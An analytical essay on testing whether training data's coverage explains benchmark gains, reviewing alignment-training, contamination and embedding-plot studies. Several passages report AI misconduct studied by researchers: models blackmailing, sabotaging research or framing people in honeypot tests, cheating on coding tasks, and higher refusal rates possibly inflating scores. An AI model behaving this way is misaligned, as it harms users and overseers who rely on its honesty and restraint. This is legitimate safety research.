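Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether training in good behaviour carries over to situations very different from those in training. They had a language model write conversations that test 15 beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and planning for what could go wrong. The conversations covered 12 domains, including health, law and engineering, and each came with criteria for a good answer, which the researchers used to set the reward.

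The researchers trained a baseline model by reinforcement learning on a standard mix of data. They gave a second model the same amount of training but replaced 5% of the mix with the new conversations. On held-out conversations of the same kind, the second model scored 0.607, compared with 0.406 for the baseline. They then ran 53 evaluations developed independently of the training data, on subjects such as deception, health advice and reward hacking (getting a high reward by cheating). The second model beat the baseline on 44 of them, and the average gain over all 53 was 9.1 points. After correction for multiple tests, 30 gains and three declines were statistically significant.

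Some of the evaluations and some of the training conversations were about health. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore trained another model without the health and science conversations, and its scores on health and mental-health evaluations still improved by similar amounts. They also trained a model using only health conversations for the 5%. This model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 non-health evaluations, with 14 significant gains and one significant decline. On coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

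These runs are good evidence that the gains did not require training conversations on the same topic as the test. But "without health" applies only to the 5%. Jagadeesh and colleagues note in their summary that OpenAI uses health data at several stages of training. The baseline also had this earlier exposure to health data, so that exposure cannot by itself explain the difference between the models, although the new training may have built on it.

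The model refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, which might have raised its scores. When the researchers counted only the cases where neither model refused, it still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations. The model may also have become stronger in general, since its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, rose from 23.4% to 30.5%. That could account for some of the gains on other evaluations.

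It is also unclear how distant the evaluations were from the training conversations, because some may draw on the same tendency towards honesty, as the researchers acknowledge. To look for such shared features, they ran PCA on the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations. The first component explained 28.2% of the variance, compared with 15–21% when they shuffled the scores. This suggests that the evaluations have a little in common, though the average correlation between two of them was only about 0.11. Even if two evaluations both test honesty, their query embeddings could make them look unrelated.

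### When close data generalises poorly

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic were trying to reduce agentic misalignment, which is harmful behavior by a model that acts on its own with tools. Their main tests were honeypots, fictional situations that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They compared training data very close to these tests with data more distant from them.

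They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios that Claude had written to resemble the honeypots. Training on about 85 million tokens of this data, with well-reasoned answers, reduced the rate of misconduct on the honeypots from 22% to about 1%, but did not reduce misconduct in a broader automated audit that used other situations. The smaller set of advice on users' ethical dilemmas, mentioned earlier, was less similar to the honeypots but reduced misconduct on them just as much, and it gave the best overall result in the audit.

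Anthropic's released models showed a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the honeypot-like scenarios, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky to train on the test's distribution because doing so makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

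A coverage analysis would have favoured the honeypot-like scenarios because they were closest to the test. But the experiment doesn't show that distance itself helped, since the advice data differed from the scenarios in both queries and answers.

Distant data does not always help either. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, on documents about AI systems that face a choice between good and bad conduct. One model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini trained on 230,000 documents in which the AI behaves well, another trained on the same number in which it behaves badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then received the same reasoning training, which included no safety training.

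The researchers used three groups of evaluations:

- Multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios. The model trained on good conduct did best and the one trained on bad conduct did worst. The gap was smaller on questions from a safety textbook than on the questions used to generate the documents.
- Seven chat evaluations. Both midtrained models did at least as well as the third model. They scored about the same as each other on five evaluations, and each did better on one of the other two.
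- Evaluations of the model as an agent. Average scores did not differ significantly between the three models.

OpenAI concludes that the effect weakens as the evaluations become less similar to the training documents. That is plausible, but the researchers judged the similarity themselves instead of measuring it. The groups of evaluations also differ in format, and a choice between two given answers may reveal a slight preference that has no visible effect in a long task. To test the conclusion, an analyst could measure each evaluation's similarity to the documents and plot the effect against it, preferably using evaluations that share a format.

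The chat results also suggest that the documents' topic mattered more than the conduct they described. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents made alignment more salient to the model. Without the run on documents describing bad conduct, the researchers might have credited the improvement to the good examples.

### Keeping the queries and changing the reward

In the OpenAI study of beneficial traits, the 5% differed from the standard data in both its conversations and its reward. To separate the effects of the two, Jagadeesh and colleagues ran the control mentioned earlier, which kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following.

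Only the model with the trait reward improved significantly, and query coverage cannot explain this because it was the same in both runs.

| | Ordinary reward | Reward for beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| Standard queries | Baseline | Not tested |
| Trait conversations | No significant gains on 10 evaluations | Significant gains on 7 of 10 |

Without a run that uses the trait reward on standard queries, we can't tell whether the conversations were also necessary. They may have been, because a reward for honesty has little effect if the queries never elicit dishonest answers.

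The study also compares each model with the baseline instead of testing the two rewards against each other, and its error bars show variation between samples, not between repeated training runs. Still, a difference of seven to none is hard to explain by chance alone.

In supervised training, the equivalent test is to keep the prompts and change the answers. Kutasov and colleagues made their advice data in several steps, including one that rewrote the prompts and another that rewrote the final answers. Misconduct on the honeypots was about 1% with all the steps, 2% without the prompt rewriting (a difference within the margin of error), and 19% without the answer rewriting. So the answers mattered much more than the wording of the prompts.

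They also added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to chat-based safety training while keeping users' requests fixed. The tools were never useful for those requests. Misconduct on the honeypots fell faster during training, by a small but significant amount. Since the tools and system prompts changed together, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the tools.

Changing the reward sometimes makes little difference. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on reward errors, describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on maths problems with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards, so about three quarters of the gain did not depend on rewarding right answers. With random rewards, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on a newer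 maths competition.

The review gives three competing explanations. First, the training algorithm limits how far each update can move the model, which may have strengthened Qwen's existing habit of reasoning in code. Second, Qwen may have seen the benchmark before. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Third, stronger models may benefit more, whatever their family.

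The effect of training data also depends on the starting model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later version gained more on average. Even a plot of the queries, answers and rewards would have been identical for both. An intervention should therefore start from the model that the claim is about, because a result from another model is weaker evidence.

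### Building training and test sets with known gaps

In real training data, an analyst rarely knows everything that is missing. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, avoided this problem by listing all of the roughly 7 million valid programs in a small language of arithmetic formulas with up to six operations. They trained small transformers from scratch to write a program from 1,000 examples of its inputs and outputs.

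They measured how far apart programs are in behaviour, by comparing the shapes of the curves the programs compute, and in structure, by comparing how the formulas are built. For example, x + x and 2 × x behave the same but have different structures.

In the first experiment, all the programs could appear in training, but some kinds appeared more often than others. The table shows how often the model's first attempt was correct. Each row is a training set and each column a test set, spread evenly over behaviours, over structures, or over behaviours with varied structures for each ("both").

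| Training set | Test: behaviour | Test: structure | Test: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 30.5% | 10.6% | 9.9% |
| Structure | 13.2% | 18.4% | 15.5% |
| Both | 18.9% | 19.5% | 19.3% |

Matching the training set to the behaviour test gave the highest score on that test but greatly reduced the scores on the other two. The more varied training set did about equally well on all three. An analyst who looked only at the behaviour test would have chosen the least robust training set.

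In the second experiment, the researchers trained on programs from the central 80% of a space and tested on new programs from inside and outside that region. When the outside programs were unusual in behaviour, accuracy was 13.1% both inside and outside. When they were unusual in structure, accuracy fell from 18.8% inside to 13.0% outside, a relative drop of about 30%.

This difference matters for query embeddings. The model's query is the program's inputs and outputs, which show the program's behaviour, and its answer is the program's code. New kinds of answers therefore caused a loss, but new kinds of queries did not. A coverage analysis of the queries would have measured how far they were from the training data, which had no effect here.

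The inside and outside tests contain different programs, so some of the drop may occur because the outside programs are harder. Training another model on the outer region would show how hard those programs are for a model that has seen similar ones. There is also no gap between the two regions, so a test program just outside the boundary can have a close neighbour in the training data.

Voigt and colleagues also found that when the test distribution differed from the training distribution, solved programs were on average closer to their nearest training program than failed ones were. They take this as a sign that the models interpolate between known programs. These were small models that had to answer without intermediate reasoning, so the result may not apply to large language models.

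In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) built similar gaps into CLIP's training data. They varied which sketches and other styles appeared in training, kept the datasets about the same size, and tested every model on sketches of the same categories.

| Training data | Accuracy on test sketches |
|---|---|
| Natural images only | 19.5% |
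| Natural images and other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other categories that were answer options in the test | 28.1% |
| The same, but with sketches of categories that were not answer options | 36.9% |
| All styles, including sketches of the tested categories | 44.3% |

Adding images in other styles, but no sketches, to the training data raised accuracy by more than 10 points. Then adding sketches of some categories lowered it slightly. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut, which was to assign any sketch to one of the categories in its training sketches. They tested this by instead adding sketches of categories that were not among the possible answers, and accuracy rose to 36.9%.

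The third dataset would probably get a higher coverage score than the second because it contains sketches, yet the model trained on the third did worse. More overlap therefore does not always improve performance, even when the added data looks like the test data. Spiesberger and colleagues found that fine-tuning language models on near neighbours that are not duplicates did not raise their scores.

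### Running an intervention on a limited budget

Retraining a large model for every comparison usually takes too much compute. Even the CLIP models in the 2023 study took several days each on eight A100 chips. Fine-tuning takes much less compute, but it tests only the effect of data added at the end of training.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) saves compute by putting many experiments into one pretraining run. In one experiment, the researchers inserted the answers to questions from seven benchmarks, repeating some groups of questions more often than others. The effect of this contamination faded as training continued. After much more training, it was still significant for questions repeated 144 times and for the least repeated group, but not for the groups in between. The researchers suspect that the groups differed from the start. Training a model without the inserted answers and testing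 it on the same groups would reveal such differences, but it would use some of the compute saved.

The fading also means that the timing of the overlapping data in training can matter as much as the amount. A coverage analysis gives the same result whether a near neighbour appeared in the first week of training or the last.

Testing several amounts of overlap is more informative than comparing some overlap with none. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* pretrained small models with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers, accuracy dropped to the uncontaminated level regardless of the number of copies. Testing on altered items requires no further training, so it is easy to add to any intervention. But the researchers trained only one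 model for each combination of size and number of copies, so small differences between neighbouring amounts could be due to chance.

A developer who wants to explain a gain from fine-tuning can learn most of what they need from three kinds of run. The first uses the new data unchanged, the second replaces it with an equal amount of unrelated data, and the third keeps the new data's queries but uses ordinary answers or an ordinary reward. If the developer suspects that particular near neighbours caused the gain, a fourth run can replace only those. Each run should start from the same model and use several seeds. The developer should test all the models on the original benchmark, an altered version of it, and a related benchmark on which the starting model scores well above chance.

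## Judging a published coverage figure

The October 2026 paper *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward*, whose transfer claim was quoted at the start, also gives the scores needed to check that claim. Yang and colleagues train a model to answer questions about images by writing Python code, for example to crop and enlarge part of a photograph. Their method, Marvo, starts from images without questions or answers. One copy of the model, the challenger, writes multiple-choice questions about the images. The challenger earns more reward when a second copy, the solver, does better on a question with tools than without them. The solver then trains on these questions by reinforcement learning.

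### The figure and its two readings

Marvo runs for three rounds, each with up to 1,280 images from a pool of about 42,000. For the figure, Yang and colleagues took 100 images from each round and 100 from each of seven benchmarks. They embedded the images with the vision tower of Qwen3-VL-4B, the part of the model that turns patches of an image into vectors. They averaged each image's patch vectors and normalised the result, then reduced it from 2,560 dimensions to 50 with PCA and to two with t-SNE. All the images share one projection, so readers can compare positions between rounds.

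Most of the training images lie among the maths diagrams or near TIR-Bench, whose tasks require manipulating an image. The benchmarks of natural images, presumably V*, HRBench-4K and RealWorldQA, form separate clusters that contain few training images. Yang and colleagues draw two conclusions:

- The gains on the uncovered benchmarks come from transfer, because the training images do not overlap with them.
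- RealWorldQA, a set of everyday photographs taken largely from vehicles, gained least because the training images do not cover it.

### Checking the readings against the scores

The table shows the gain in points over three rounds for the two models in the study, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B. R-Zero, the older method that Marvo builds on, rewards the challenger for questions the solver is uncertain about.

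| Benchmark | In the plot | Marvo 7B | Marvo 4B | R-Zero 7B | R-Zero 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeMath | covered | 26.7 | 11.4 | 24.6 | 10.0 |
| MathVerse | covered | 2.7 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| MathVision | covered | 2.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| TIR-Bench | nearby | 4.6 | 1.5 | 3.6 | −0.2 |
| V* | uncovered | 5.8 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| HRBench-4K | uncovered | 6.8 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 5.8 |
| RealWorldQA | uncovered | 7.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 4.1 |

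The second conclusion is based on a factual error. RealWorldQA had the second-largest gain of the seven benchmarks in the 7B run. In the 4B run it gained little, but TIR-Bench and MathVision gained less. Its total gain since the start was never the smallest after any round in either Marvo run.

Counting each round separately gives the claim more support, though the results are mixed. RealWorldQA had the worst change in three of the six rounds but the best in another, a rise of 7.1 points in the 7B model's second round. Yang and colleagues report that the training images shifted slightly towards diagrams in rounds 2 and 3, so accuracy on RealWorldQA's photographs rose just as the training images became less like photographs. WeMath, which consists of maths diagrams, made its largest gain in round 1, before the shift.

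Coverage does not explain the other gains well either. In the 7B run, three of the four covered or nearby benchmarks gained less than every uncovered one. The exception, WeMath, fits the idea that covered benchmarks improve more. Seven benchmarks could hardly have settled the question. Even if all three uncovered benchmarks had gained less than the other four, a two-sided permutation test would have given p = 2/35, or about 0.057.

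Some of the gains may also come from the models regaining abilities they had lost, which would not require overlap or transfer in the usual sense. Before Marvo, both models were fine-tuned on examples of tool use, which seems to have harmed some of their other abilities. The 7B model's score on V* fell from 78.5% to 72.7% after that fine-tuning and returned to 78.5% after Marvo. The 4B model's score on RealWorldQA fell from 70.9% to 62.2% and recovered only to 64.2%. These comparisons are rough, because the scores from before the fine-tuning are given for reference and may come from a different test set-up. Recovery can't explain the 7B model's gain on RealWorldQA, where its score was 57.5% both before and after the fine-tuning.

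R-Zero is a useful comparison because it presumably drew on the same pool of images. With the 4B model, it gained twice as much on RealWorldQA as Marvo did. If the images were the same, the difference must come from the questions, the reward or chance. Chance alone could easily explain it, since R-Zero's score on RealWorldQA rose 5.9 points in the first round, fell 5.5 in the second and rose 3.7 in the third.

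### Whether any result could have contradicted them

Together, the two conclusions have the weakness described at the start, because the first explains a gain on an uncovered benchmark and the second explains the lack of one.

The second conclusion can be tested on its own because it implies that RealWorldQA will gain least, which turned out to be false. The first is harder to contradict because it attributes any gain on an uncovered benchmark to transfer. Only an uncovered benchmark with no gain could be evidence against it, but then there would be no gain to explain.

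A better prediction would compare two training runs. For example, the researchers could have predicted that replacing the photographs in the training set with diagrams would reduce the gain on V* by less than a quarter. The original run should show a gain on V* whether the cause is recovery, transfer or direct practice on photographs. If the cause is direct practice, most of that gain should disappear in the new run.

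### What the embeddings leave out

The figure plots embeddings of images without their questions. A photograph of a street can come with a question about the text on a small sign, the number of cars or which of two buildings is closer. Answering these questions takes different skills, but all three would appear at the same point in the plot.

Averaging over patches makes this worse for visual search. The questions in V* and HRBench-4K are about details that take up a small part of a large image. If the object a question is about fills 1% of the image, its patches supply about 1% of the average, and the embedding mostly reflects the rest of the scene. Two images can therefore be far apart in the plot even though their questions both require finding and reading a small label.

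In an example of this kind of task from the paper, the challenger receives a photograph of a living room, enlarges a bookshelf and asks what language is on the books. This is close to what V* tests. Yang and colleagues describe the training pool as a mix of high-resolution natural images, mathematical diagrams and scientific charts. So at least some of the training was direct practice at searching photographs, however few appear in the plotted sample.

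The plot also leaves out the answers. Yang and colleagues extended Marvo to eight rounds and used a stronger model to check the challenger's questions and answers. Accuracy fell from 68.5% in round 1 to 43.6% in round 8. Scores on three of the four benchmarks they followed were lower in round 8 than in round 5. Every round drew its images from the same shuffled pool, so a change in the images probably did not cause the decline. The researchers attribute it to worse training questions, which a plot of the images could not have shown.

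Finally, the plot uses the 4B model's vision tower. The 7B model's vision tower was trained separately and may represent the same images differently. The plot is therefore weaker evidence about the 7B run, where the gain on RealWorldQA was largest.

### What 100 images can show

A sample of 100 images can show that diagrams were common in a round and that street photographs were not. But even if the sample contained no photographs, up to about 3% of the round's images, or 38 of 1,280, could still have been photographs. The researchers say only that the training images "largely" miss these clusters. If 5% of the 300 sampled training images were photographs, the three rounds together probably included between 100 and 300 photographs.

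The sample is much worse for finding close matches. It contains about 8% of a round's images, so each benchmark image's nearest training image from that round has only about an 8% chance of being in the plot. The gaps between clusters may also be partly an effect of t-SNE, which does not preserve large distances.

The benchmark scores have sampling error too. V* has 191 questions, so a gain of 5.8 points means 11 more correct answers. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of about 4.4 points for the difference. A paired comparison on the same questions would be more precise and would need only the models' answers.

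### What survives and what would settle the rest

The figure indicates that the sampled training images were mostly closer in type to diagrams than to everyday photographs, and that this changed little over three rounds. The 7B model's RealWorldQA score improved while it trained on this mix. Transfer from diagrams is a plausible explanation, since a model that learns to crop and enlarge parts of a chart could use the same code on a photograph, but it has not been established.

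The easiest next step is to label the 300 sampled training images by hand as photographs, diagrams or charts. After that, the analyst could embed all the training images from the three rounds, find the nearest one to each benchmark image in the full 2,560 dimensions, and compute a split baseline for each benchmark. Embedding the question with the image would help distinguish visual search from other tasks that use similar pictures.

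The analyst could then check whether gains shrink with distance from the training data. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) did this for text problems. It clustered 44,785 benchmark problems by their embeddings, trained models on the 2,000 closest to the centre of one cluster, and tested them on five sets of problems at increasing distances from that centre. Models with 3 and 7 billion parameters improved on the nearest set, but the gains shrank with distance and became losses on the farthest set. Each set had only 80 problems, so each score has a standard error of up to 5.6 points, and difficulty may have changed with distance. Even so, this design can test a claim of broad transfer, and the results contradicted that claim.

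The decisive experiment for Marvo would be to train on three versions of its training set, all the same size: the original mix, one with diagrams and charts in place of the photographs, and one with extra street photographs in place of some diagrams. If scores on V* and HRBench-4K rose as much with the second set as with the first, the gains would not depend on photographs in Marvo's training. If RealWorldQA scores rose clearly more with the third, that would support the gap explanation. Each round has only 10 training steps for the challenger and 20 for the solver, so running several seeds should be feasible.

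### A similar figure for text

*Interlock* (Hao, He et al., 2026) makes a similar argument about text. It generates office-style tasks in which an agent must update every file affected by a decision, such as a schedule and a budget after a flight change. It embeds the task statements from training and from three benchmarks with the text embedder BGE-M3, projects them jointly with PCA and t-SNE, and uses the result to argue that its gains are out-of-distribution transfer.

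The gains are more consistent than Marvo's. Two Qwen3.6 models improved by 3.2 to 6.6 points on every benchmark score, and the researchers kept the test items out of task generation and training. But the task statement is only a small part of what the agent must handle. Each task also includes a workspace of files, and the difficulty lies in the conflicts and dependencies among them. Two requests about different subjects can require the same chain of updates. Hao and colleagues attribute the value of their data to such dependencies, so their explanation works best if the training and test tasks have similar structures. A plot of the task statements can show differences in subject or wording, but not in structure.

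A control run is better evidence than the plot. The researchers also trained both models on ClawGym, an existing set of agent demonstrations, and scores fell on every benchmark except Harvey LAB, where they rose by about a point. Agent training in general therefore does not explain the gains. However, the ClawGym runs used released demonstrations, while the Interlock runs used each model's own successful attempts, so both the tasks and the source of the answers changed. Training each model on its own successful attempts at ordinary tasks would separate the effects of these two changes.

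They also varied the number of subject areas in training while keeping the number of attempts fixed, and broader coverage improved results. This could mean that the model learns a more general skill from variety, or that more of the benchmarks' subjects appeared in training. Replacing the areas closest to one benchmark with other areas would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Comparisons that report more

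Some recent papers include the numbers that these two arguments need. *Watch and Learn* (2026), on teaching models to learn from example images in a prompt, places each distance d between a training source and a benchmark on a scale with two reference points:

calibrated distance = (d − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The scale's floor is the distance from the training source to held-out images of the same source, and its ceiling is the distance from the training source to ordinary photographs from the COCO collection. One family of benchmarks, based on synthetic CLEVR images, scored 8%, and 93% of its images had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to a training image. The researchers excluded this family. The other benchmarks scored 70% to 170%, which the paper describes as closer to unrelated photographs than to the training data. That description overstates the result, because the scale does not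 measure the distance between the benchmarks and the photographs. A value of 70% means that a benchmark is closer to the training source than the photographs are.

*Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026) compares three sets of training prompts with four benchmarks. On the part of one benchmark that asks for text in images, two random halves of the prompts had an average nearest-neighbour similarity of 0.504, compared with 0.426 for the closest training set and 0.334 and 0.257 for the others. With a second embedding model, the closest set was the same in 16 of 22 benchmark categories, so in about a quarter of the categories the result depends on the embedder. The paper also reports that 123 of the 553 prompts in GenEval, another of the benchmarks, have a near-duplicate in one training set, all of them template variants.

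*NexForge* (2026) is a useful example of how to present a plot of text queries, although it compares two training sets with each other. It supplements a PCA plot of 4,000 task descriptions, half terminal tasks and half office tasks, with measures computed on the full embeddings. A simple classifier identified the task type 98% of the time, but random pairs had an average similarity of 0.571 within a type and 0.503 across types. The clear clusters in the plot are therefore real, but tasks of the same type are on average only slightly more similar than tasks of different types.

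Captions can also help readers judge a figure. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), which plots model responses, states in its captions that PCA was fitted for each panel to 20 ordinary responses and 200 responses written under special instructions. It also gives each panel's explained variance and notes that the plots do not establish separation in the full space. Readers can calculate from these counts that ordinary responses make up only 9% of the fitting sample, so PCA may drop the direction that separates them from the other responses.

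Checking for leakage requires a search for matching items rather than a plot. *Towards On-Policy Data Evolution for Visual-Native Multimodal Deep Search Agents* (2026) checked three full training sets against 2,586 test questions and 2,371 test images. It looked for shared web addresses, matching questions and answers, high word overlap, and identical or similar images. Manual review found that all 51 candidate images from the search were false alarms. This is good evidence that the new training data contains no copies of test items, but weaker evidence that it contains no paraphrased questions. The search did not cover the base model's earlier training data.

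### A table for authors and reviewers

| Claim | Least evidence that supports it | Common error |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Benchmark items did not leak into training | A search of all the training data the claim covers, for copies and paraphrases, with a check of the closest pairs and a measured miss rate | Relying on a low average similarity or a small sample |
| (b) The gains are transfer | A gain from distant data alone, compared with equal training on unrelated data, as in the health-only run by Jagadeesh and colleagues | Treating a gap in a plot as proof, and ignoring earlier training |
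| (c) The model will do well because the data covers the benchmark | Higher scores on covered items than on uncovered items of equal difficulty, confirmed on a benchmark not used to choose the measure | Treating overlap in two dimensions as closeness, and closeness as the same skill |
| (d) The low score is due to a gap in the data | A run that fills the gap and raises the score more than an equal amount of other new data does | Picking the gap after seeing the scores |

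### What a figure should report

Yang and colleagues describe their sampling, embedding and projection well enough for someone to repeat most of the work. Their account of the figure lacks the variance kept by the 50 components and a split baseline, and the paper gives the size of the image pool as 42,124 in one place and 44,643 in another. A complete description would include:

- the exact query text or image, what the analyst left out, and the share of inputs cut off by the length limit
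- the training stage, the size of each dataset, the number sampled from each and how the analyst drew them
- the embedder and its version, any instruction added to the input, and how the analyst averaged, normalised and centred the vectors
- the fitting sample and each dataset's share of it, and for t-SNE or UMAP also the settings and random seed
- the explained variance of the plotted components, or of the components kept before t-SNE
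- a nearest-neighbour measure in the full space, with a split baseline from samples of the same size
- the result with a second embedder
- the claim the figure is meant to test, and the result that would have counted against it
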